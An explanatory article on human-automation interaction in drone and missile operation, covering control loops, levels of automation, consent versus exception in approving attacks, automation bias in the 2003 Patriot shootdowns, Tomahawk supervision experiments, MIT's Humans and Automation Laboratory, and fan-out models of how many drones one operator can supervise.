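# Human-automation interaction in drone operation and the Humans and Automation Laboratory at MIT

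## How drones are flown from the ground and how control is shared with a machine

A drone is an aircraft with no one on board. Older military papers call it a UAV, an unmanned aircraft or an uncrewed aircraft. These names are slightly misleading, because every drone has operators on the ground who fly or supervise it. How much of the work they leave to a computer varies greatly between drones. Human-automation interaction is the study of this division of work and its effects on people's attention, judgement and mistakes.

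Researchers in human-automation interaction studied cockpits, air traffic control, power stations and undersea vehicles first, and applied their concepts to drones when armed forces began to use them in large numbers. Much of the early experimental work on drones came from the Humans and Automation Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), under Mary "Missy" Cummings, a former US Navy fighter pilot.

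### Crews and control loops

Two drones that the US military used heavily in the wars of the 2000s, the Predator and the much smaller Shadow, each needed two people at the controls. The Predator's pilot sat in a ground station with a stick, a throttle and the view from a camera in the aircraft's nose. A sensor operator in the next seat steered the main camera and, for a strike, kept the laser on the target. The Shadow's crew divided the work similarly, with one person controlling the aircraft and the other the camera. Long missions also needed relief crews, and other people launched the aircraft, repaired it and studied the video.

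The pilot of a small camera quadcopter does both jobs alone with a handheld controller, usually within sight of the aircraft. In one respect the work is much easier, because the quadcopter's flight computer adjusts the rotors many times a second to keep it level, and a typical model hovers if the pilot lets go of the sticks. Racing drones often fly with far less of this help, so letting go of the sticks is risky. Crew size is therefore a poor guide to how much flying people do, and it is more useful to ask which tasks they do.

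*Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007) divides the tasks into three nested control loops. The innermost loop keeps the aircraft in stable flight by repeatedly reading its speed, height and attitude and correcting them. The next loop is navigation, which means reaching waypoints and targets on time while avoiding threat areas and no-fly zones. The outermost loop is the mission and its payload, usually a camera, and it requires someone to watch the sensor output and decide what to do about it. A trained pilot does the innermost work almost without thinking, but the outermost takes judgement and experience, which Cummings and colleagues thought in 2007 that automation could not in general supply. Image-recognition software has since taken over some of that work. Alongside the three loops, the operator also checks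 that all the aircraft's systems are within normal limits. Cummings and colleagues draw this check with a dashed line because a busy operator gets to it only now and then.

The mission loop depends on the navigation loop, which depends on the flying loop, but not the reverse. An aircraft that has stalled will not reach its next waypoint, and one that is lost will film the wrong road, but missing a target does not stop the aircraft from flying. Flying by hand also takes up most of the operator's attention, leaving the rest for navigation and the mission. Cummings and colleagues link numerous Predator crashes to operators getting these priorities backwards, for example by becoming absorbed in the video and neglecting the flying.

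An autopilot therefore relieves the operator of the most demanding task first. The MIT group compared published experiments in which one person controlled several vehicles, and found that every research team had automated the innermost loop and none had discussed the choice. By then every drone had the technology to automate this loop, but some organisations still insisted that a human fly the aircraft by hand. The group treated this insistence as a problem of culture more than of engineering.

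Once a computer keeps the aircraft stable, and perhaps navigates as well, the operator's job becomes supervisory control. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at MIT, defined this as a person interacting with a computer from time to time, getting information back and giving new commands, while the computer runs the process in between. An operator who enters a new waypoint and then turns to something else for ten minutes is doing this. *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles* (Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini, 2010), a review for the US Army, sets out the five roles that Sheridan gives the supervisor. A drone operator might plan a search route, instruct the computer to fly it, monitor the flight, intervene if the aircraft drifts towards a storm, and afterwards use what happened to plan the next route better. An operator who plans and instructs poorly has to monitor and intervene more later.

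On a quiet flight, operators spend nearly all of their time monitoring. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) anticipated this well before the Predator, describing jobs that combine "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do".

### Levels of automation

Supervisory control ranges from a computer that offers a few suggestions to one that does nearly everything. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) introduced a ten-level scale to describe that range. It covered remotely operated undersea vehicles with mechanical arms, but researchers soon applied the scale to almost any machine with a computer in it. The scale's wording has changed over the years, and the table follows the version in Chen and colleagues.

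| Level | Who does what |
|---|---|
| 1 | The person decides and acts without any help |
| 2 | The computer lists all the options |
| 3 | The computer narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | The computer suggests one option |
| 5 | The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | The computer carries out its suggestion unless the person vetoes it within a set time |
| 7 | The computer acts, then informs the person as necessary |
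| 8 | The computer acts, and informs the person only on request |
| 9 | The computer acts, and its program determines whether to inform the person |
| 10 | The computer decides and acts alone, whatever the person does |

A single number describes a drone's automation only crudely. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, therefore divided the work into four stages (gathering information, analysing it, deciding, and acting), each with its own level of automation. For example, a drone might automatically sweep its camera along a road and draw a box around every vehicle it detects, but not suggest which one matters, and fire only when a person pulls the trigger. That drone is highly automated in the first two stages and hardly at all in the last two. Another drone could have the same average level of automation but be far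 more dangerous to supervise.

The paper also warns that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity", a problem that recurs in later work on drones. When a task is automated, the operator has to watch the automation, understand it and be ready to take over from it. Parasuraman and his co-authors wanted designers to judge each choice of automation level first by its effects on the person, including workload, complacency and loss of skill, and then by factors such as the automation's reliability and the consequences of a wrong action.

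The US Department of Defense funded many studies of such scales, which it called "levels of autonomy", but the Defense Science Board, which advises it, recommended abandoning them in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012). The Board's task force argued that a mission involves many simultaneous functions that change as it proceeds, so a drone can be at several levels within the same minute. The scales also focus attention on the computer, although success depends on the computer and its operator together. The most serious problem was that program managers had treated each higher level as a more advanced product, which led to brittle designs with gaps that additional staff then had to fill. The Board proposed that designers instead state which mental tasks the person and the computer each perform, for each phase of a mission and each rank in the chain of command, and what they give up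 by dividing the work that way.

The Board did not hold Sheridan responsible for this. It thought he had wanted a vocabulary for describing the relationship between person and machine at a given moment, and that others had turned it into a plan for development. Sheridan seems to have agreed. Canellas and Haga (2020), writing about automated cars, quote him as saying in 2018 that the levels were never meant as "a prescription for designing automation".

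Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, go beyond criticizing how people used the scale and doubt the idea itself. A designer would like to predict, for example, how much moving from level 4 to level 6 will reduce workload and awareness. An earlier analysis by Linda Onnasch and others had pooled 18 experiments and found trends of this sort, but Jamieson and Skraaning point out that only four of the 18 used anyone other than students. They took those four, added their own experiment with licensed nuclear plant operators, and correlated the level of automation with performance on the main task during normal operation. The correlation, which can range from −1 to 1, was −0.816 in a drone-routing experiment, 1 in a study of airline pilots, and zero in the other three.

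That is a poor result for a predictive theory, but it comes from only five studies, and a zero in this method means only that no difference reached statistical significance, which happens easily in small experiments. The paper also reports that several airlines began with policies that defined rigid levels of cockpit automation, then dropped them because pilots combine the autopilot's functions in ways that do not fit a ranked order. It also describes a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling where a speaker asked whether anyone found the levels useful, and nobody did.

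Jamieson and Skraaning were responding to David Kaber, who had defended the scales in the same journal. Kaber conceded that the evidence was inconsistent, but he still found the levels useful, wanted finer ones, and saw no reason to discard the best tool the field could offer designers before a replacement existed. His paper also lists conceptual objections. One is serious for a weapon: according to the summary in EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*, the levels "do not identify responsibility for system outcomes".

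Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied more specifically in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, arguing that Jamieson and Skraaning's data did not properly test the lumberjack effect. This is their name for a trade-off in which a higher degree of automation improves performance and lowers workload while the automation works, but makes matters worse when it fails, as a taller tree falls harder. If they are right, an average taken over normal operation will miss the harm, because it occurs during rare failures.

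Calling an entire drone "level 6" conveys very little, so the scale is probably best kept for Sheridan's modest purpose of describing who does what in one function at one moment.

### Approving an attack, or failing to veto it

Much of the argument about armed drones depends on the step between levels 5 and 6. Suppose a drone is filming a road, and its software marks a truck as a target.

Management by consent (level 5) and management by exception (level 6) differ in what happens when the operator does nothing, though the displays may look almost identical. Under management by consent, the operator sees the mark and a request for approval, and the drone attacks the truck only if the operator approves. If the operator refuses, is looking at another screen or is away, the drone does not attack. Under management by exception, the operator sees the same mark with a countdown. The drone attacks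 when the time runs out unless the operator vetoes the attack, whether the operator agreed, hesitated or never saw the message.

People often call the first arrangement "human in the loop" and the second "human on the loop". These phrases are less precise than the definitions, because some writers use "on the loop" for any supervisory control. Diplomats and lawyers have since argued about what human control of a weapon should mean.

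Consent seems the obvious choice with one drone, but with several, requests can arrive faster than the operator can check them. If each drone marks one vehicle a minute and a proper check takes ten seconds, three drones keep the operator busy for half of every minute and six for all of it. Under consent, any further requests then have to wait. Exception removes the queue, but it can let an attack go ahead before the operator has properly checked the target. If the veto window is 15 seconds and a second truck appears when the operator is two seconds into checking the first, only seven seconds remain when the operator gets to the second, which is too short for a proper check.

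Experiments have given mixed results on whether management by consent or management by exception works better. Cummings and colleagues report that Heath Ruff and co-workers found better performance, awareness and trust under consent for operators with up to four simulated drones. They also cite work from their own laboratory in which exception improved the scheduling of high-level tasks for several drones, and performance under consent could fall steeply as workload rose. Both results could hold if consent works well only when the operator has time to consider each request. The MIT group concluded that exception can be effective when time is short and the right response is clear, as in shutting down a reactor close to a critical state, but can be dangerous in military command, where so much is uncertain. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot missile system ran by exception,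 with operators given about 15 seconds to veto a launch, and it shot down a British and an American aircraft.

### What researchers measure

Workload is the demand that tasks place on an operator's attention and thinking. Researchers can't observe it directly, so they use indirect measures. The most common is a questionnaire. In the best known, NASA's Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), people rate a task they have just done for mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how well they think they performed. It is inexpensive but depends entirely on what people remember and are willing to admit. Researchers can also add a secondary task, such as pressing a button whenever a light comes on. If the operator reacts more slowly, the main task is leaving less attention to spare, although the extra task also adds to the workload. A third method is to record heart rate, pupil size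 or the electrical activity of the brain. These can be measured continuously without asking the operator anything, but fear and caffeine also raise heart rate. Hancock, Jagacinski and colleagues (2013), in *Human-automation interaction research*, review attempts to classify an operator's state from moment to moment, along with the history of adaptive automation, in which the computer takes on more or less of the work as conditions change.

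Utilisation is a simpler measure, the share of working time an operator spends busy with tasks. Someone who spends 45 minutes of an hour on tasks has a utilisation of 75 per cent. An experimenter can calculate it from a session log without asking anyone. It does not measure how hard those 45 minutes were, and it depends on what counts as busy. Researchers usually don't count plain watching, so an operator who stares at an empty road for an hour can have a utilisation close to zero and still be exhausted.

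Situation awareness means noticing what matters, understanding it and foreseeing what will happen next. An operator watching the truck on the road might notice that it has stopped, understand that it is outside a clinic, and foresee that people will come out to meet it. Each part can fail separately. A common test is to freeze a simulation without warning, blank the screens and ask the operator what was going on.

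Mica Endsley, a US psychologist and engineer who did much to define situation awareness, argues in her slides *Situation Awareness and the Future of Automation* that the more automation a system has, and the more reliable that automation is, the less likely its overseers are to know what they need to know and to be able to take over. She calls this the automation conundrum. Reliability makes the problem worse because people sensibly stop checking something that is nearly always right. According to a U.S. Air Force report, automation can also raise workload through its complexity, and decision aids often make people slower without making them more accurate.

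Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's recommendation without checking it. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment by Dietrich Manzey and others in which people supervised a simulated system with an automatic aid for diagnosing faults. The aid helped them with both their main and secondary tasks. When it gave a wrong diagnosis, about half of them followed it.

Automation bias also affects decisions about targets. Cummings and colleagues cite work by R. D. Dunlap on a system in which armed drones proposed plans and an operator accepted, rejected or replaced them. In one experiment the operators had fallen into "automatically accepting the usually correct proposals", and at the higher levels of automation they destroyed more things that were not targets. This happened even though the system worked by consent, so a rule that a person must approve every attack does not ensure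 that the person checks the proposal first. Cummings and colleagues expect the bias to be stronger under exception, which is plausible, since the plan then goes ahead unless the operator makes the effort to object.

### More automation, more aircraft

Most of these difficulties were already in the literature in the early 2000s, when the hope that one person could control several aircraft drew money into the field. A single Predator took two people to fly, and the Pentagon wanted to reverse that ratio. Its 2005 roadmap for unmanned aircraft called for research into the conditions under which it could allow one pilot to control several at once. The reasoning started with the innermost control loop and worked outward. An autopilot frees the operator from flying the aircraft, and automatic navigation then frees the operator from steering between waypoints. The reasoning was that an operator left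 with only the mission to manage should be able to manage several missions at once.

The MIT group's comparison of earlier experiments also suggested that operators could handle more vehicles when navigation and decisions were more automated. However, all the experiments took place in simulators and were designed to answer other questions, and the group assigned their levels of automation afterwards. In most cases, an expert observer judged whether performance was acceptable. Other researchers were trying to estimate fan-out, the number of vehicles one operator can control, and to account for the time a drone in trouble waits for its operator's attention.

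In 2012 the Defense Science Board, though critical of the scales, still expected well-designed automation to let one person operate several drones for many types of mission. With budgets tightening, it thought the savings in staff might be an important benefit. Raytheon was already advertising a system by 2007 that let one operator control several aircraft, and Lockheed Martin had a prototype that added ground vehicles. At the time, Cummings and colleagues thought that researchers were "only beginning to grasp the nuances" of how a person would cope with controlling several vehicles.

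## Missile supervision and the founding of the MIT laboratory, 2003 to 2007

The MIT group's early drone research grew out of work on missiles. Supervising a cruise missile that can take new orders in flight is much like supervising a drone that does not return. An air-defence battery is less like a drone, but its crew, like the operators of armed drones, must be able to stop a computer that has picked the wrong target. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, this safeguard failed twice in eleven days, when US Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and then an American F/A-18, killing three airmen.

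### The Patriot shootdowns

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a van where two people watch screens. The radar tracks airborne objects, and a computer classifies each one by its flight path and whether it answers a coded radio challenge (identification friend or foe, or IFF). The crew sees each classification as a symbol on the screen.

The battery then works by consent in semi-automatic mode and by exception in automatic mode. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s, thinks the mode suited Safeguard but not Patriot, which operates at lower altitudes, where the sky is more crowded and objects are easier to misidentify. The Army's early guidance told crews not to use it. They used it anyway against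 Iraqi Scuds in the 1991 Gulf War, because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to handle each step, and the Army had great confidence in it after the war.

The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait at 2.48 am local time on 23 March 2003, which official reports give as 22 March because they use Greenwich time. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles when the aircraft began its descent. The symbol on their screen showed an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, heading straight for them. The aircraft did not answer the identification friend or foe (IFF) challenge, so the crew launched.

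The RAF's board of inquiry found many contributory factors:

- The Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered models from all over the world, so they were very broad, and a Tornado descending towards its base met them.
- The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit. The pilot and navigator therefore had no reason to follow the procedures for flying without it.
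- The battery could have recognised the aircraft by a second, unencrypted IFF code, but nobody had loaded those codes.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew reached their headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, and could not see the wider picture of the airspace.

After this, commanders wanted an extra check before each launch. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone brought a launcher back to ready. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false track that the computer classified as a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. He meant them only to prepare, but in automatic mode the order allowed them to fire, and the first available launcher did. The interceptor's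 seeker searched for the missile and found an F/A-18 instead. Hawley thinks the director either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot it under pressure, and he doubts that the launch crew knew for certain what they had shot at.

A third incident nearly ended the same way. According to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), a crew had left their battery running automatically while they took cover, and its radar mistook an American F-16 for an enemy. The F-16 fired on the battery, but nobody was hurt.

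Accounts of the shootdowns differ on how long the operators had. *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*, the MIT group's 2007 paper, gives about 15 seconds to veto the computer's decision. (It also dates the shootdowns to 2004, though the Army report it cites is from 2003.) According to the RAF board, the operators who shot down the Tornado had about one minute to decide, while Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, gives less than ten seconds for the same decision. These figures may measure different intervals, such as the time from the symbol's first appearance or from the moment the battery was ready to fire, but none of the three sources defines its starting point. The 15 seconds is best taken as a rough figure for the system rather than a measurement of either event.

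There is also some doubt about whether the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado failed to veto anything. According to both the British summary and the US Central Command's investigation, reported in *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), the crew fired the missile, which sounds more like approving a wrong target than failing to stop an automatic launch. The F/A-18 shootdown is a much clearer failure of management by exception, because the battery fired without anyone deciding that it should.

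### How far automation bias explains them

The MIT group presents both shootdowns as automation bias under combat stress. It adds that the displays were confusing and often wrong, and that the operators admitted they lacked training.

Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, described his operators' job as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic. In 2004 he asked Hawley's laboratory to investigate because he too was worried about their "absolute trust in automation".

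If this was automation bias, though, it is hard to say which check the battery crew skipped. The obvious one was the IFF challenge, which got no reply. But that was hardly an independent check, because the computer also used the lack of a reply to classify the aircraft as a missile. The crew had no link to the wider air picture, so a sceptical operator would have had little else to check. Waiting would probably have helped, since the RAF board thought the computer would have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But if the track had been a real anti-radiation missile, waiting might have killed the battery crew.

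It would have helped the crew to know how unlikely the computer's answer was. The Defense Science Board (2005) counted some 41,000 coalition sorties during the war, against nine enemy ballistic missiles that Patriot engaged. US batteries made eleven engagements, nine against those missiles and two against friendly aircraft. The two mistakes amounted to only about one in 20,000 sorties, but to 18 per cent of the engagements. When nearly everything in the sky is friendly, even very rare errors make up a large share of the alarms. The record was worse for anti-radiation missiles, because all nine correct engagements were of ballistic missiles and the only target that a US Patriot crew shot down as an anti-radiation missile during the war was the Tornado.

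The RAF board found that training taught Patriot crews "to react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system", and that it covered generic threats but not false alarms. According to an Army briefing obtained by Government Executive, tactical control officers had spent twelve years concentrating on ballistic missiles, and some of the skills needed to keep track of aircraft had "atrophied".

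Hawley puts these failings in a causal order that starts long before the war. Designers automated what they could and left the rest to the operators, without working out what those tasks were or whether people could do them. Operational tests then showed that the software sometimes misclassified aircraft, but the developers did not fully fix the problem and the warnings did not reach the training courses. Apparent success against the Scuds strengthened the belief that the system was right. Units drilled their crews in set routines, which the Army's board of inquiry criticised as "rote drills", and put inexperienced people in key positions. Hawley argues that automation bias was the natural result by the time the first missile was fired, and that most people in the operators' place would have done the same.

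The danger was known from earlier tests. CBS News reported that a 1996 Pentagon document described "very high 'fratricide' levels" in trials in the early 1990s. Fratricide is the military word for shooting at one's own side. Philip Coyle, who oversaw Pentagon testing from 1994 to 2001, told CBS News that the crews in his tests would have shot down friendly aircraft if they had been firing real missiles.

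Hawley has a stake in this account because he warned the Army against relying on automatic mode in a 1992 paper, and the shootdowns proved him right. But the RAF board and the Defense Science Board separately reached much the same conclusions. The Defense Science Board found that the IFF system "performed very poorly", as it had in many exercises, that batteries could be almost alone on the battlefield for lack of shared information, and that largely automatic operation, which would have suited a heavy missile attack, did not suit a sky full of friendly aircraft.

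Automation bias therefore seems to be part of the explanation for the Tornado, but it came fairly late in the sequence. The software made the first mistake, the faulty IFF and missing codes removed the evidence against it, and the crew had learned to trust the result. The term fits the F/A-18 less well. The director was wrong about which mode the batteries were in, and being more suspicious of the target would not have helped him realize that "ready" meant "fire". He might still have stopped the interceptor in flight, and an Army board recommended a reprimand because he did not. Hawley thought this was hindsight. *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004) reported that Central Command eventually decided no disciplinary action was warranted.

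McCarthy's MIT thesis, *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (2013), reanalysed the Tornado case using Nancy Leveson's method for studying accidents. The method is based on the idea that serious accidents can happen even when no single part of a system has failed, so analysts look for missing controls and poor communication between parts. That seems a better starting point than asking whether the person or the machine was to blame, though in this case the Tornado's IFF had also failed.

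After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred the Patriot batteries from firing, even in self-defence, without its specific approval for each launch. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for this, so the rule in effect took Patriot out of the war. The Army later added more oversight to the chain of decisions and began teaching trainees how to question the computer's classifications. Yet in a 2006 trial of new software meant to correct the faults, crews again shot down simulated friendly aircraft far too often, and in 2017 Hawley was still reporting such errors in tests, particularly when events departed from the script. He concludes that an automated weapon with an undertrained crew is fully automatic in practice. He still thinks high automation is necessary against a mass missile attack, because people approving each shot could be overwhelmed.

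### One person and sixteen Tomahawks

Researchers cannot tell from two shootdowns, each with a dozen causes, how much any one cause contributed. They need experiments in which many people do the same task under conditions the researchers can vary. Cummings had begun such experiments with a different missile before she arrived at MIT.

Earlier Tomahawk cruise missiles flew a planned route to a fixed target. The Navy's new Tactical Tomahawk could also loiter and accept a different target in flight, so an operator had to decide when to redirect a missile and which one to send. If a mobile missile launcher appeared, the nearest Tomahawk might not have enough fuel, another might have the wrong warhead, and a third might already be on its way to a more important target. Redirecting a missile also left its original target uncovered. The missiles flew and navigated themselves, so the operator worked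 only in the outermost of the three control loops, the mission loop.

Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain, an engineer at the University of Virginia, tested how many missiles one person could supervise. Forty-two US Navy personnel used a two-screen simulator to supervise 8, 12 or 16 missiles in flight. When urgent targets appeared, participants had to reassign missiles to them while also handling secondary tasks of varying difficulty.

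Participants coped with 8 and 12 missiles. With 16, they did significantly worse on three measures of performance, and their situation awareness fell. The MIT group's later statement that one operator could control up to twelve Tomahawks comes from this result. The experiment tested no number between 12 and 16, so the real limit for this task could lie anywhere in that range. Cummings and Guerlain noted a similar pattern in air traffic control, where controllers handling 17 aircraft did worse than those handling 10 or 11.

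The participants were sailors rather than students, which makes the result more convincing than many in this field. But the missiles needed very little supervision. A drone that sends back video for someone to interpret, or that needs help with its route, would take much more of a supervisor's time, and twelve would probably be far too many.

The more influential finding was that performance fell markedly once utilisation, the share of time an operator is busy, passed about 70 per cent. Cummings and Guerlain proposed this as a threshold for predicting how many people a system needs. If each missile gives its supervisor three minutes of work an hour, a planner who follows the rule would assign 14 missiles, or 42 minutes of work, rather than the 20 that would fill the hour.

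Why should people get worse when they still have almost a third of their time free? Part of the answer is that work does not arrive evenly. Queueing theory has a simple formula for this. If tasks arrive at random and vary randomly in length, the average wait before someone can start on a new task is

average wait = average task length × *u* / (1 − *u*),

where *u* is the utilisation. If a typical task takes 20 seconds, a new one waits 20 seconds on average when the operator is busy half the time. At 70 per cent it waits about 47 seconds, and at 90 per cent it waits three minutes. An urgent target may be gone by then. The operator also needs some of the "free" time for watching the screens, and this may be why awareness suffers too.

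In the formula, the wait lengthens faster and faster, with no sudden change at 70 per cent or anywhere else. The threshold is therefore a useful rule of thumb from one kind of experiment, not a fixed property of the human mind. It should be possible to set it higher for tasks that can wait, but it may need to be lower for tasks where seconds count.

### Chat messages and wrong recommendations

To measure workload and awareness, Cummings added a chat window to the same simulator and sent participants questions through it. Navy ships already used chat to communicate, so this seemed more natural than freezing the screen. Unexpectedly, some participants became fixated on answering the messages and neglected the missiles, according to her 2004 paper in the Humans and Automation Laboratory's *HAL Reports*. Their performance on the mission fell, and they lost track of the situation.

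This complicates the measurement, because the tool for observing attention also diverted it, but it is a valuable finding about operators. Redirecting missiles was the participants' main job and the messages were secondary, yet a message that needs an answer can be harder to ignore than a missile that is flying normally. Cummings describes the work as the first to quantify how instant messaging degrades performance in command and control, and she quotes a military spokesman who said that managing chat in current operations was sometimes a "nightmare". She proposed displays that adapt to what the operator is doing and might, for example, hold back routine messages while a target is waiting.

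Her other paper of 2004 dealt with automation bias in decision aids for urgent choices like these. The MIT group later concluded from its evidence that people are likely to approve a computer's recommendation even when the system is unreliable. The size of this effect varies greatly with the task and the aid, but it can be large. In the experiment by Dietrich Manzey and others, about half the participants followed a wrong diagnosis.

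If people in a laboratory also approve a machine's bad recommendations, without any doctrine that they should trust it, then the Army's training cannot be the whole explanation for why Patriot crews did so. Better training would presumably reduce the problem without removing it. The laboratory evidence cannot show how much this general tendency contributed to the Tornado shootdown, though, because nobody in a simulator believes that a missile is about to kill them.

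### The Humans and Automation Laboratory

Cummings had flown the F/A-18, the type of aircraft that the Patriot battery later shot down. She earned a mathematics degree at the US Naval Academy, served in the Navy from 1988 to 1999, and became one of its first female fighter pilots after the government lifted its ban on women in combat aircraft in 1993. After leaving the Navy, she taught engineering at Virginia Tech, then studied for a doctorate in systems engineering at the University of Virginia, with a thesis on decision support for military command.

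She finished her doctorate in 2004 and joined MIT's aeronautics and astronautics department, where she directed the Humans and Automation Laboratory. The laboratory dates from about that year, and its report series includes her 2004 chat paper. The laboratory built on older work at MIT, where Thomas Sheridan had been studying supervisory control since at least the 1970s. It adopted his definition of the term and, like him, asked what exactly the person is supposed to do once the computer has taken over the steering.

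Graduate students and younger researchers did much of the daily work. Sylvain Bruni and Paul Mitchell worked on the early studies of one operator controlling several drones, and later researchers included Andrew Clare, Fei Gao and Jason Ryan. They usually built a simulator and logged everything volunteers did while using it. One of the later simulators resembled a video game in which one person supervised several unmanned vehicles. The sponsors included the Office of Naval Research and Boeing, which helps explain why many of the experiments had a military setting.

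Besides weapons and drones, the laboratory's reports cover nuclear control rooms, aircraft carrier decks, the displays that intelligence analysts use to find the leaders of a terrorist network, and repair workers who deal with faults in power and telephone lines. One study compared power and telephone repair work to see whether a single display could serve both. It found that workers in the two jobs needed very similar information, even though their equipment was different.

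The laboratory was still publishing in 2013, when Cummings left MIT for Duke University. There she set up a successor with the same initials, the Humans and Autonomy Laboratory. In October 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road-safety agency, named her a senior adviser on safety. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, criticised the appointment because she had questioned the safety of the company's driver-assistance software, and the agency later required her to stay out of matters involving Tesla. She left the agency in January 2023 and became a professor at George Mason University, where she directs a centre for autonomy and robotics.

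## How many drones can one person control? Models and tests, 2003 to 2012

The Tomahawk experiments produced a limit for one type of missile and one set of tasks. Drone designers want to know the limit for an aircraft before it exists, because it determines how many operators the buyer must train and whether the automation reduces staffing. Running an experiment for every proposed design is slow and expensive. In the early 2000s, researchers began looking for a formula that could predict the limit from a few measurements.

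### The fan-out formula

Computer scientists Dan Olsen, Michael Goodrich and Jacob Crandall worked on the simplest model, which was meant for ground robots. It estimates fan-out, the number of vehicles one operator can control, from two durations. Neglect time is how long a vehicle performs acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long the operator then needs to restore acceptable performance.

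Suppose a drone can search a valley for ten minutes before it needs a new search area, and the operator takes one minute to choose one and enter it. During those ten minutes the operator can spend a minute on each of ten other drones, and then the first one needs help again. That makes 11 drones in all:

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1 = 600 / 60 + 1 = 11.

This works only under ideal conditions. The drones have to be identical, do independent jobs and need help one after another at even intervals. The operator has to know at once which drone needs help, turn to it without delay, and spend no longer on each drone when there are 11 than when there are two. Somebody also has to decide what counts as acceptable performance. A drone that may stray 500 metres from its route can go longer without attention than one that may stray only 50, so a laxer standard gives a larger fan-out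 for the same drone and operator.

An operator with 11 of these drones would also be busy all the time. If performance falls once people are busy more than about 70 per cent of the time, as the Tomahawk work suggested, the limit would be seven.

### Adding the time that drones wait

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, argued that the formula left out something important. A drone in trouble often has to wait before its operator starts to help, and in the air a long wait can mean losing the aircraft. They added this wait time to the denominator:

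fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + wait time) + 1.

If each drone in the example waits 60 seconds every time it needs help, the fan-out falls from 11 to 6 (600 / 120 + 1).

Some of the waiting comes from queues. People can solve only one complex problem at a time, so if two drones need new routes at the same moment, one has to wait until the operator has finished with the other. The rest comes from problems that the operator has not noticed, such as a drone circling over a target it should have left. This can happen when the operator is overloaded or bored, and the wait can last from seconds to minutes.

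A drone also waits while the operator understands the problem and thinks of a solution. Cummings and Mitchell counted this time as part of the interaction time. This time includes remembering what the drone was supposed to be doing, which they could not measure separately because their software recorded only what people did with the mouse.

The corrected formula gives the number of drones at which, on average, one drone at any moment is either waiting for help or getting it. In the example, that number is six. An operator with six drones would be working only half the time, because a waiting drone does not take up the operator's time as interaction does. A designer who could tolerate an average of two drones waiting or getting help would arrive at a larger number. Cummings and Mitchell offered the formula as an upper limit, not as a prediction of how many drones a person could actually control.

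It also needs more data than the original. A single drone never has to queue, so researchers have to put several drones under one operator and measure how long the drones wait.

### Four drones and four displays

Cummings and Mitchell used data from an experiment that the MIT laboratory had first reported in *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005). Each participant supervised four simulated drones that had to destroy a list of targets, each within its own time window. The drones flew their planned routes by themselves, but the participant had to change the plans when, for example, a new target appeared, a dangerous area opened up on a route, or a drone developed a fault and had to go home. Participants also received questions from an imaginary commander in a chat window.

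The 12 participants were mostly students and young officers. Nine had some experience as pilots, but none had operated military drones. After 90 minutes to two hours of training, each did two 30-minute sessions, one with seven events that required replanning and one with 13. The simulation ran several times faster than real life to fit a whole strike into half an hour.

The laboratory divided the participants among four displays, three people to each. The levels in the table are those of Sheridan's ten-level scale.

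| Display | What the computer did | Who armed and fired the weapons | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text table | Listed each drone's schedule and its next expected action | The participant | 1 |
| Timeline | Drew the schedules as coloured bars, one above another | The participant | 2 |
| Timeline with recommendations | Also highlighted periods when several drones would need attention at once, and suggested changes to the schedule | The participant | 4 |
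| Timeline with automatic firing | Armed and fired unless the participant vetoed it within 30 seconds | The computer | 6 |

Most of the waiting came from problems that the participant had not noticed. These accounted for 63 per cent of it in the easier session and 72 per cent in the harder one, though the difference could be due to chance. Queues accounted for only 5 and 11 per cent. The rest was time drones waited while the participant worked on them. The formula's wait time excludes this last part, and without it, unnoticed problems made up about nine-tenths of the waiting in both sessions.

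Cummings and Mitchell then put the waits from the harder session into their formula. Compared with the original formula, the estimated number of drones per person fell by 36 per cent with automatic firing and by as much as 67 per cent with the other displays. The 36 per cent fall is perhaps more interesting, because automatic firing should have removed most of the reasons for a drone to wait. But these capacities are calculated. Everyone in the experiment supervised four drones, so it did not test how people performed with fewer or more.

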